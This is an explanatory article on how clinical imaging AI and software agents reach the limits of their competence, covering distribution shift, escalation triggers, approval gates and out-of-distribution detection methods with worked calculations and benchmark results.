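# Competence limits and human approval for AI in clinical imaging and software agents

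## What does it mean for an AI system to reach the limit of its competence?

The competence boundary of an AI system is the limit of the inputs and tasks on which people have shown that it performs well enough for its use. Systems regularly meet cases beyond this boundary. For example, a program that reads head scans may receive one from a patient unlike any in its training data. A software agent, in which a language model carries out a chain of actions on code, databases and other systems, may receive a file in a format new to it. Most such systems return an answer anyway, and it often looks no different from a good one. Hospitals and companies therefore try to detect these cases and pass them to a person. An imaging tool usually reads one case at a time, while an agent takes a series of actions, so an early mistake can affect everything it does afterwards.

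*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance for British hospitals, includes a case study of the problem. An emergency department used an AI triage tool that moved abnormal CT head scans to the top of the on-call radiologist's list. During a busy shift, a child with an intracranial haemorrhage (a bleed inside the skull) was scanned. The tool was not approved for children, and the scan stayed in the ordinary queue for several hours. The radiographer had noticed the abnormality during the scan but told nobody, assuming that the tool would flag it. The College calls the case both a "hypothetical illustration" and an anonymised clinical example, so it is safest to read it as a realistic scenario. In 2022 the American College of Radiology warned the public about a similar real case, in which an AI tool had failed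 to detect a haemorrhage in a child.

Much of what went wrong was outside the algorithm. Adults and children shared one reporting list, and staff did not know the tool's limits. The College does not specify whether the software missed the bleed on the child's scan or never assessed the scan. The radiologist could not tell the difference, because the scan would be unflagged either way. The tool's success with adults made matters worse, since every adult scan moved up the list lengthens an unflagged child's wait. The Yale radiologist Joseph Cavallo raises this risk in an interview with Hall (2026), in *Can AI Triage for CT Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhages Have an Impact*.

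The department kept the tool for adults and changed its reporting system so that every child's head CT goes to the top of the list, abnormal or not. That rule is an escalation trigger, a condition that sends a case or an action to a person whenever it is met. The rule uses only the patient's age, so it needs no image analysis.

### How new data can differ from the training data

A model learns from examples, such as scans paired with the right diagnosis. The examples follow a distribution, which is the pattern of how often each input occurs and which answers go with it. Write X for the input and Y for the correct answer. The distribution P(X,Y) then splits into two parts:

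P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X)

The distribution of a model's data combines P(X), which describes how common each input is, with P(Y|X), which describes how likely each answer is for a given input. Testing the model on held-back scans from the hospital that supplied its training data measures performance on that distribution but doesn't guarantee performance on another. An input that differs in kind from the training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD). *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) classifies changes in distribution by which part changes.

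In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, P(Y|X), stays the same. New scanners, imaging protocols and patient groups can all cause it. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site where a routine software upgrade to the mammography system altered contrast and image processing. This tripled the AI tool's recall rate, and the tool flagged nearly half of all studies. Setting a new decision threshold for the upgraded software brought the rate back down.

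An AI system can reach the limit of its competence when it is given a disease or object of a kind that was absent from its training. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls this semantic shift. In *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues trained a model to sort brain MRI scans into two groups, cognitively normal and Alzheimer's disease, and then gave it scans showing strokes and large tumours. The model could only answer with one of its two labels, neither of which describes a stroke. Models often assign high confidence to such answers.

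In **label shift**, also called prevalence shift, how common each disease is, P(Y), changes while each disease looks the same as before. This happens, for example, when a haemorrhage detector moves from a trauma centre to an outpatient clinic, where bleeds are far rarer. The term is not used consistently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses "label shift" to mean the arrival of a new class.

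**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y|X), the relationship between inputs and correct answers, for instance because doctors adopt new diagnostic criteria. A software agent might face it when a shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14. The same customer request can then need a different answer, so inspecting the inputs will not reveal the shift.

Abdelsamea and colleagues add conditional shift, in which the same disease looks different in another group of patients. Scans of children can involve several shifts at once. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric neuroradiology* points out that skull shape and the insulation of nerve fibres vary with age, so a model may misclassify normal development as disease.

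The type of shift matters because the remedies differ. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) note that lightly recalibrating the model's outputs often corrects for a change in the mix of cases, but can do serious damage if the images themselves have changed. The two shifts can also produce similar symptoms. A jump in positive results might come from more disease or a new contrast setting, and the count of positives alone is not enough to tell which.

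### Three boundaries that people confuse

"Outside its competence" can mean that an AI system is outside the use its maker declares, outside the region its training data covers, or outside the region where someone has tested it and found it good enough. The competence boundary is the edge of this last region. Hodge and colleagues show how the three differ, using a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign falls outside the declared use. A rare European sign falls within it but appears in too few training images. The model may also have failed to learn another European sign because of how its developers tuned it.

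The same gaps appear in head CT. *Revolutionizing Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* compares a commercial detector, Viz.ai ICH, with neuroradiologists on 4,203 consecutive scan reports from one institution. The tool found 85% of all bleeds but only 44% of those in the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled spaces. Because the tool is meant to find bleeds, a patient with a ventricular bleed is within its declared use but, on this evidence, outside its competence boundary, and a check of age and scan type would not exclude that patient.

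An AI tool can also perform well outside its declared use and training data. In *Performance of an Adult-Trained AI Algorithm for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, Cavallo, Marla Sammer and colleagues tested a tool trained on adult scans and cleared in the US for adults. They ran it on 1,996 head CTs of children aged 6 to 17, from 21 sites. It detected 94.2% of the bleeds and correctly classified 94.7% of the scans without one, which is comparable to its performance in adults. The study was retrospective, and the researchers want a prospective trial before anyone uses the tool on children. Still, a hospital that bars such a tool for children of this age may be giving up faster readings.

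That result can't be assumed to hold for babies or for other tasks. In *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 studies, 18 of which reported worse performance in children. Models found 68–100% of lung nodules in adults but only 26–68% in children. Performance was worst in children aged two and under. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* reports a similar age gradient for models that detect an enlarged heart. Among healthy children under 11, younger children had more false alarms. Matching the contrast of the children's images to the adult ones did not eliminate the gradient, which suggests that anatomy was a large part of the cause. So the maker's limit is adulthood, while the limit that the evidence supports depends on the task and may fall in the middle of childhood. Even the maker's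 limit can be hard to find. The Royal College of Radiologists cites a review in which suitability for children was unclear for 41% of devices.

The training region is a poor guide to the limit of a software agent's competence, because the agent's language model learns from vast collections of text that outsiders mostly cannot inspect. That leaves the declared task and the measured performance as guides. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, in which the agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Two of the systems answered 72.8% and 72.5% of cases correctly, so each was wrong on more than a quarter of the cases, all of which belonged to the declared task.

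### What a trigger can ask

An escalation trigger can be based on an unfamiliar input, an uncertain answer, or high stakes. The invented cases below show why none of these can substitute for the other two.

| What holds | Imaging | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Only the input is unfamiliar | A new X-ray machine produces a test image of a healthy volunteer. The model returns "normal" at 99%, and no patient's care depends on it. | An agent summarises a log file in a format new to it. The content is plain, and a mistake would change nothing. |
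| Only the answer is uncertain | A routine hand X-ray for bone age splits the model 52 to 48 between neighbouring ages. The advice is the same for both. | Two locations for a new function in a familiar codebase look equally good. Moving it later takes a minute. |
| Only the stakes are high | A textbook bleed appears on an adult scan from the usual scanner. The model returns "bleed" at 99%, and surgery may follow. | An agent has the correct command for deleting old customer records, a job it has done in hundreds of tests. Nobody can undo the deletion. |

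Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, examined a haemorrhage detector's own confidence score as a threshold for clinical use, in a cohort of 2,960 scans. Such a threshold flags cases where the model is uncertain, but it can miss a scan unlike anything in training if the model is confidently wrong. The rule that moves every child's scan to the top is a crude test of unfamiliarity, in a setting where the stakes are already high. The stakes depend on what people or machines do with the model's answer, not on its score, so someone has to write them down in advance.

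### Who decides, and when

Abstention means that the model gives no answer on a case, while deferral means that the system passes the decision to a person. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) distinguishes the two by what happens next. Research on deferral usually assumes that a human expert takes over and includes that expert's accuracy in the calculation. After an abstention, a default rule may decide the case instead. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) gives a standard example of deferral, in which a triage system may filter the clear-cut examinations but sends the borderline ones to expert radiologists.

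Escalation is broader and covers sending a case, an action or a finished result to a person. Escalation and abstention can each occur without the other. In Chatrath and colleagues' audits, an agent could return "indeterminate" either because the record lacked data or because the case was medically ambiguous. If the record lacks the necessary blood test, "indeterminate" is the correct verdict and doesn't need a clinician's review, while a definite "yes" might still need one.

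Approval means that a person accepts an action or result before it takes effect, and an approval gate is the point where the action or result waits for that person. Override means that a person cancels or replaces what the system produced. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) describe a person who must approve each decision as a gate, and a person who watches a process and can stop it as a switch. If the person does nothing, the action never occurs with a gate but goes ahead with a switch. An older scale of automation treats "executes if the human approves" and "gives the human a limited time to veto" as neighbouring steps, which obscures the fact that they differ in kind.

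In the emergency department, no report went out without a radiologist, so the radiologist was a gate for the diagnosis. Nobody approved the order of the list, but the radiographer could have acted as a switch by phoning the radiologist. Gaube, Langer and colleagues argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that intervention requires both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the control to act on it. The radiographer seems to have had both, but trusted the machine. The department's later rule is what Baum and Laux call anticipatory, because people set the limits before the cases arrive.

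*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes software agents that make most routine decisions while people handle exceptions, high-risk actions and judgement calls. The person who approves an agent's actions is often just the user. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), agents that ask for approval blur the line between user and overseer. The same paper notes that the EU's AI Act requires overseers to be able to override the system and to watch for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

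### How to measure a detector

All of this depends on detectors, whether they look for bleeds or for unfamiliar inputs. The percentages in the study of children aged 6 to 17 correspond to these counts:

| | Tool flags the scan | Tool does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Bleed present (172 scans) | 162 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| No bleed (1,824 scans) | 97 false positives | 1,727 true negatives |

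Sensitivity is the share of real bleeds that the tool flags, here 162 of 172, or 94.2%. Specificity is the share of bleed-free scans that it does not flag, here 1,727 of 1,824, or 94.7%. A false negative is a bleed that the tool misses, and a false positive is a bleed-free scan that it flags. For a detector of unfamiliar scans, a "positive" is an unfamiliar scan, so a false negative is an unfamiliar scan that the system classifies as familiar.

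A doctor who sees a flag needs to know the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct. Here it was 162 / 259, or 62.5%, so about three in eight flags were false. That error rate may be tolerable for triage, where a false flag means a radiologist reads a healthy child's scan early, but it would be far too high if the flag were the sole ground for surgery.

Positive predictive value also depends on the share of scans that show a bleed. At a clinic where that share is 1%, the same tool would catch about 94 of the 100 bleeds in 10,000 scans and raise about 525 false alarms. Only 15% of its flags would be right, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

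Most detectors produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more bleeds but also raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three scans with bleeds score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two healthy scans score 0.6 and 0.1. The scan with a bleed scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one bleed and one healthy scan, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

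A high AUROC can coexist with many false alarms. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a study in which 61 readers assessed prostate MRI scans. Without AI help, their AUROC was 0.882. At the study's reported cut-off, their sensitivity was 94.3% and their specificity 46.7%, so they flagged more than half of the cases without significant cancer.

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If it gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 of them are right, it is overconfident. A model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every score in the five-scan example would change the probabilities but leave the AUROC at 0.83. A model can also be calibrated without being useful. If it gave every child in the study an 8.6% chance of a bleed, it would match the true rate exactly but could not distinguish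 children with a bleed from those without. The same model would no longer be calibrated in the clinic where 1% of scans show a bleed.

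## How can an imaging system recognise an unfamiliar scan?

Suppose an AI tool that outlines lung tumours on CT scans was trained only on patients with lung cancer. If it is given a scan of a patient with a pulmonary embolism (a clot in an artery of the lung), it will probably outline a tumour anyway. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) tested such a tool on scans from outside its task in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, and it outlined at least one "tumour" on almost 90% of them.

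A hospital can place three checks between the scanner and the tool, starting with the one that needs the least computation. The first reads the file's header to confirm the body part, the second assesses image quality, and the third uses the model's outputs or internal features to compute how unusual the scan is. The embolism scan is a sharp, correctly labelled chest CT, so it should pass the first two checks but not the third.

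### The file header and the body part

Medical images come in a format called DICOM, which combines the pixels with a header that records the type of scan, the body part, the scanner settings and details of the patient. A rule that checks these fields and admits only chest CTs of adults takes almost no computation. Standard validation programs also catch missing fields and out-of-range values, as *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) describes.

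Headers are often wrong. For *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* (Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists checked the body part recorded for X-rays at two hospitals. They changed 3.9% of the labels at one and 12.8% at the other. *Deep Learning–driven classification of external DICOM studies for PACS archiving* cites an older count that put the error rate at 15.3%. According to *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research*, one cause is that staff pick a preset protocol meant for another body area because it suits the patient's anatomy.

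The image can be a better guide to the body part than the scan's label. Mitsuyama and colleagues trained a model to recognise the body part from the image alone. They tested it on 91,490 X-rays from the hospital where radiologists had corrected 12.8% of the labels. The model was right on 98.5% of them, although the hospital had supplied no training data. A hospital can therefore compare the model's answer with the label and send the scan to a person when they disagree.

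Gross mismatches are easy to spot. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) set out to separate photographs of the retina from other images, such as chest X-rays and pictures of skin. A simple classifier used 39 hand-made measurements, of which the most useful were how round the bright region is, whether the corners are dark and how smooth the texture is. It reached an AUROC of 100%, level with a deep network, and at the lowest resolution took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. (These studies mostly give AUROC as a percentage.)

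Such results are weak evidence of how a filter will handle harder cases. The filter in *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) was 99% accurate, but it was tested on only 50 brain MRIs and 50 very different images, including ordinary photographs. The test included no brain CTs or damaged MRI slices. Researchers call an unfamiliar input far-OOD if it is very different from the training images and near-OOD if it is similar to them, as the embolism scan was.

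Scanner settings are harder to check than body parts. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) trained a model to match each MRI with its own header, so that a poor match suggests an error in one of them. The model detected severe header errors with an AUROC between 97.6% and 99.7%, but subtle errors were harder to detect. Even an error-free header can leave out relevant information. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026) found that the reconstruction kernel, the filter that makes a CT image sharper or smoother, affected the AI's measurements of nodules, while noise affected whether it found them. The header alone did not reveal these effects.

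A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, could in principle check the image and the header together. However, *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that models that had correctly found a defect in the images could drop the finding when they then received contradictory header data. The same models were mostly cautious when they received both at once. The paper recommends testing models with the data in the exact order a hospital's software delivers it, and hiding the header from any model that fails.

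### Image quality

A blurred or badly cropped scan can cause a model to fail even if the patient is typical. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, built a set of checks using X-rays from 39 centres in seven countries. Their quality score had a specificity of 96.7% but a sensitivity of only 34.0%, so it missed about two-thirds of the poor images. Nearly all the missed images had scratches or dead pixels. When the researchers excluded images with those faults, the score caught all the remaining poor images, including those with blurring, low contrast, excessive sharpness or large empty margins.

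So a quality check can work very well on the faults it covers and miss the rest. The embolism scan has none of the faults the check covers, so it goes on to the model.

### Scores from the model's outputs

A classifier turns an image into a long list of numbers, its features, and then turns the features into one raw score per label, called a logit. Write f₁, f₂ and so on for the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

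pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The simplest detector takes the **maximum predicted probability** and treats a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar scan:

score = 1 − max pᵢ

**Entropy** uses all the probabilities and measures how evenly the model spreads them:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally probable. It ranks scans the same way as maximum probability when there are two labels, but the rankings can differ when there are three. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have an entropy of 0.67, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have the same maximum but an entropy of 0.95.

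The **energy score** skips the probabilities and uses the logits directly:

E = −T log Σ exp(fᵢ/T)

T is a constant called the temperature, which can be set to 1. Large logits give a low energy, which counts as familiar. Energy reflects the overall size of the logits, whereas softmax depends only on the differences between them. For example, a scan with logits of 4 and 0 and a scan with logits of 10 and 6 both get a top probability of 98.2%, but their energies are −4.02 and −10.02. If familiar scans usually produce large logits, energy will flag the first scan as unfamiliar and maximum probability won't.

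A tool that outlines tumours gives a probability for every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel). Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan averaged each score over the voxels that the tool had marked as tumour, which gives one number per scan.

### Why confidence can stay high far from the training data

Most classifiers, like the Alzheimer's model that received scans of strokes, have no label for "none of these". This matters because they often don't split their probability evenly across the labels when an input is unfamiliar.

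A model might separate two kinds of nodule by a single feature x, with logits of x and −x, after training on nodules between x = −2 and x = 2. Its top probability is 88% at x = 1 and 98.2% at x = 2. At x = 5, far outside the training range, it rises to 99.995%. The model has learned where the boundary between the two labels lies, and its confidence grows with distance from that boundary, whether or not there were training examples that far away. Energy fails here too. Lower energy is read as a sign of a more familiar input, but energy falls from −2.02 at x = 2 to −5.00 at x = 5, so the nodule outside the training range is scored as more familiar than those inside it.

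Gutbrod and colleagues trained a model to name the instrument in video frames from gallbladder operations. When it answered "grasper" on familiar frames, its average probability was 79%. On frames from robotic kidney surgery in pigs, which used different instruments, the average probability for that answer was 94%. The features of the new instruments mostly fell close to those of graspers. Detectors that use the model's outputs to flag unfamiliar frames had an average AUROC of 34% on these frames, considerably worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

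A model with two labels reduces hundreds of features to two logits, and a scan can be unusual in ways that the logits no longer show. This is why it helps to check the features when looking for unfamiliar scans.

### Scores from internal features

The **Mahalanobis distance** measures how far a scan's features x lie from the average μ of the training scans, taking into account how the training features vary and move together. The covariance matrix Σ records that variation:

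D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Suppose there are just two features. In the training scans each has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and their correlation is 0.8, so when one is high the other usually is too. Then

Σ = [100, 80; 80, 100] and Σ⁻¹ = (1/3,600) × [100, −80; −80, 100]

Scan A has features (65, 65) and scan B has (65, 35). Each differs from the mean by 15 on both features, so they are the same straight-line distance from it.

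Scan A: D² = (100×15² − 2×80×15×15 + 100×15²) / 3,600 = 9,000 / 3,600 = 2.5, so D ≈ 1.6

Scan B: D² = (100×15² + 2×80×15×15 + 100×15²) / 3,600 = 81,000 / 3,600 = 22.5, so D ≈ 4.7

Scan A follows the usual pattern, but scan B does not. If the training features follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, about 29% of familiar scans lie at least as far out as scan A, and about one in 77,000 lies at least as far out as scan B. Checking each feature separately would have passed both scans. Detectors for classifiers usually fit one mean per label and measure a scan's distance to the nearest mean.

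The bell shape is an assumption, and it can be a bad one. If the training scans come from two hospitals and form two separate clumps, their overall mean lies in the empty space between, and a scan that belongs to neither clump can get a small distance. **Nearest-neighbour distance** avoids the problem by comparing the new scan with actual training scans:

score = ‖f(x) − f(z_k)‖

Here f(x) is the new scan's feature list and f(z_k) is that of its k-th closest training scan. However, the hospital has to store the features of every training scan, which raises privacy questions.

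**Normalising flows** keep the idea of a probability distribution but let it take almost any shape. A flow is a reversible function, which training adjusts until it turns the features of familiar scans into a standard bell curve. Write z = g(x) for the result. The density of the original features is then

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂g/∂x)|

and a low value marks an unfamiliar scan. The last term corrects for how much the function stretches or compresses the space around x. Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, built theirs from four layers. Each layer leaves one part of the features, x₁, unchanged and uses it to rescale and shift the other part:

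y₂ = x₂ × exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

Small neural networks compute s and t. Because x₁ is still available afterwards, the step is easy to undo, however complicated s and t are. Lotfi and colleagues applied the flow to the classifier's features because flows on raw pixels often pick up low-level image statistics.

### What happened when researchers compared them

OpenMIBOOD, the benchmark that supplied the Alzheimer's and surgical examples, covers microscope slides of tumours, surgical video and brain MRI. Gutbrod and colleagues assembled 14 datasets and tested 24 detectors that work on a finished model without retraining it. On near-OOD cases, averaged over the three areas, maximum probability had an AUROC of 53.2% and energy 48.8%, which is about chance. Mahalanobis distance on the features of the second-to-last layer reached 78.6%. ViM, which combines energy with a measure of how far a scan strays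 in directions where training scans barely vary, reached 80.7%. For brain MRI, energy reached only 69.7% on scans of hearts and abdomens, while Mahalanobis distance and ViM separated them perfectly.

A version of Mahalanobis distance that combines many layers of the network ranked first, with 96.1%. The researchers caution that this result may be misleading, because early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which change with the scanner. The method was almost perfect on tumour slides from another species, scanner and institution, but did far worse on slides with a different cell type from the same species, scanner and institution. Much of its success therefore comes from recognising equipment. This helps a hospital detect a new scanner, which is a matter for monitoring over time, but is less useful for finding an unfamiliar disease on the old one.

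Lotfi and colleagues built a second benchmark, MedOOD, which separates the kinds of change more cleanly. Their model graded brain tumours on MRIs of adults, and 155 further scans of such patients served as the familiar test cases. The flow had an AUROC of 84.61%, against 80.87% for Mahalanobis distance and 80.65% for ViM. The average conceals a steep gradient:

| What changed | AUROC of the flow |
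|---|---|
| Organ (abdomen, lower spine) | 100% |
| Type of scan (CT, other MRI sequences) | 94.4% |
| Image faults (motion, noise, low resolution and others) | 91.0% |
| Patients (children, patients in sub-Saharan Africa) | 70.3% |
| Diagnosis (stroke, multiple sclerosis, epilepsy surgery, healthy) | 68.4% |

The detector scored 59% on strokes alone. It did best on changes that a header or body-part check might also have caught, and worst on those that no simpler check could catch. Difficulty also depends on which scans count as familiar. In OpenMIBOOD's brain test, which uses scans from the same stroke collection, Mahalanobis distance averaged 96% across strokes, tumours and CTs.

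Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan designed their detector for the hard group, which includes the embolism scan. They cut four cubes from the scan around whatever the tool has outlined as tumour, and collect 1,488 features from five stages of the network. A random forest, which averages the votes of 1,000 decision trees, then classifies the scan as familiar or not. Unlike the other detectors, the forest trains on both familiar and unfamiliar scans. The researchers used 2,056 CTs, of which 140 showed lung cancer. The rest showed embolisms, chests of patients who had tested negative for COVID-19, kidney cancer or healthy abdomens.

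The forest's AUROC was 95.8% for embolisms, 93.3% for the COVID-negative chests and 100% for the abdominal scans. For embolisms, maximum probability and energy both scored 88.6%, and Mahalanobis distance scored 87.3%. Mahalanobis distance used the same features as the forest, so the gain over it must come from the forest and its examples. A forest with the same examples but conventional measurements of the tumour's shape and texture reached only 88.7% on embolisms, so the features matter too.

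In practice, a detector will meet types of scan that it never trained on, so the researchers tested it by leaving out one type at a time. When the forest had not trained on embolisms, its AUROC for them fell to 91.2%, which was still higher than the other methods achieved. Training on 20 familiar and 20 unfamiliar scans was enough for an average AUROC above 90%. *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy and Ren, 2022), an earlier study of skin photographs, also kept its test conditions out of training. It reports an AUROC of 79.4% on rare skin conditions for a model that had trained on other rare conditions. That is much lower than for the lungs, and near-OOD cases vary widely in difficulty. The lung detector also has no region to examine on the roughly 10% of unfamiliar scans where the tool outlines nothing, so a hospital would need a separate rule for those.

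Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied models that outline the liver. They counted a scan as OOD if the model outlined it poorly, usually meaning an overlap score with the expert's outline below 95%, so their detectors had to predict failure rather than unfamiliarity itself. Applied to the raw features of the first MRI model, Mahalanobis distance did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 48%, and inverting the 75.5-gigabyte covariance matrix took 2.6 hours. The model had trained on 337 scans, far too few to show how so many features vary together. The team then used principal component analysis to keep only the 256 directions in which the training scans varied most. This raised the AUROC to 93% and cut the calculation to under three seconds.

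But plain maximum probability did even better on that model, with 96%. On scans from a second hospital, with a retrained model, maximum probability dropped to 57%, while Mahalanobis distance reached 85% and nearest-neighbour distance 87%. These numbers are uncertain because the first test had 27 scans, the second had only seven poor outlines among 352, and the researchers tried many settings for each method and reported the best.

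### No method wins everywhere

| AUROC (%) | Maximum probability | Energy | Mahalanobis | Best in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMIBOOD, near-OOD average | 53 | 49 | 79 | Many-layer Mahalanobis, 96 |
| MedOOD, brain MRI | 47 | not tested | 81 | Normalising flow, 85 |
| MedMNIST, small medical images | 86 | not tested | 65 | Normalising flow, 94 |
| Lung CT, embolisms | 89 | 89 | 87 | Random forest, 96 |
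| Liver MRI, first hospital | 96 | 55 | 93 | Repeated runs, 100 |
| Liver MRI, second hospital | 57 | 61 | 85 | Nearest neighbour, 87 |

"Repeated runs" means running a model several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the answers disagree. The model must be built to allow this, and most finished products may not be.

The ranking changes even within one study. Lotfi and colleagues also tested on MedMNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images, with abdominal CTs as the familiar ones. Maximum probability beat Mahalanobis distance by 21 points on MedMNIST but lost to it by 34 on MedOOD. The flow ranked first on both datasets, but its developers ran both tests, and OpenMIBOOD did not include it. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports 81% for energy on everyday photographs, 59% for Mahalanobis distance and 46%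 for its many-layer version, which came first in OpenMIBOOD. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less than photographs and so form tighter clusters of features, but the exact reason is still unknown.

So a hospital can't simply choose the detector that won a published benchmark. It has to test several on its own model, using familiar scans and the kinds of unfamiliar scan it is most concerned about. It could also combine detectors' scores. In *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness*, Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues (2026) added confidence, energy and Mahalanobis scores to a chest X-ray model, and the combination flagged images of other body parts. Such images are easy to recognise as unfamiliar, so the result is no evidence that combining scores would catch an embolism.

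### Setting the threshold

A common way to set the threshold is to run the detector on familiar scans that were not in the training set and choose the score at which 95% of them pass. This fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5%, but not the sensitivity, which depends on which unfamiliar scans turn up. With such a threshold, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan's forest wrongly accepted 15.2% of the embolism scans and 25.5% of the COVID-negative ones as familiar. When the forest had not trained on the type of scan being tested, the figures rose to 25.7% and 43.2%.

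Lotfi and colleagues use FPR95 to mean the percentage of familiar scans that a system flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. Some papers use the name for the reverse, so readers should check the definition. Lotfi and colleagues' flow model had an FPR95 of 67.74% on MedOOD. At that rate, a hospital that wanted to catch 95% of unfamiliar scans would also send about two-thirds of its familiar scans to a person.

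Even a much better detector runs into the same trouble as the haemorrhage tool at a clinic with few bleeds. Take 10,000 scans, of which 1% are unfamiliar, and a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the detector's 585 flags (15%) are correct, because familiar scans far outnumber unfamiliar ones. The same detector would be right in fewer than 2% of its flags if 0.1% of scans were unfamiliar, two-thirds if 10% were, and 95% if half were.

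Test sets tend to have a high share of unfamiliar scans, which makes flags look more reliable than they would be where such scans are rarer. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan used equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar scans. MedOOD has about 2,000 unfamiliar scans and 155 familiar ones, so a detector that flags scans at random would be right in about 93% of its flags. Maximum probability ranks scans slightly worse than chance on MedOOD, yet it scores 92.9% on a measure of how often flags are right. AUROC does not depend on the mix of scans, but for the same reason a hospital can't use it to predict how many false flags to expect.

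Whether 495 false flags are too many depends on how bad a false flag is compared with a wrong answer. Guha Roy and Ren propose a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, including any answer on a condition that the model doesn't know, and half a point for needlessly declining to answer on a familiar one. In the example, the penalty without a detector would be 100 points, one for each unfamiliar scan. (This assumes that the model misreads all of them, which is true by definition for a disease that is not among its labels but not for every unfamiliar scan.) With the detector, the penalty would be 257.5 points, 10 for the missed scans and 247.5 for the false flags, so under this scoring the hospital would be better off without it.

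The detector's benefit equals its harm when a false flag is 90/495, or about 18%, as bad as a missed scan. The real figure could well be lower if a radiologist was going to read the scan anyway, because a false flag then does little harm. If the AI would otherwise have settled the case alone, each false flag adds a whole reading. The other remedy is a stricter threshold. If raising it cut sensitivity to 60% but lifted specificity to 99.5%, the detector would raise about 110 flags, 60 of them correct, and the penalty would fall to about 65 points. However, 40 unfamiliar scans would then go unflagged, up from 10.

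## Does an unfamiliar scan mean a wrong answer?

No. A model can be right about a scan unlike its training data and wrong about one that looks ordinary. **Novelty detection**, another name for OOD detection, looks for unfamiliar inputs. **Failure detection** looks for wrong outputs, whatever the input. All four combinations occur:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scan | A tool outlines the liver correctly on a CT from its usual hospital. | On another CT from that hospital, the tool leaves out part of the liver's left lobe. |
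| Unfamiliar scan | A tool trained on adults finds a bleed in a ten-year-old's head CT. | A model trained to detect Alzheimer's disease gives that answer for a stroke. |

A perfect novelty detector flags every unfamiliar scan (bottom row), including those the model gets right, and misses errors on familiar scans (top row). How much this matters depends on how often each combination occurs. Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, give counts for a tool that outlines the liver on CT scans at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. The outline was good enough on 387 of 400 scans from the centre's own database and on 95 of 100 scans from other institutions.

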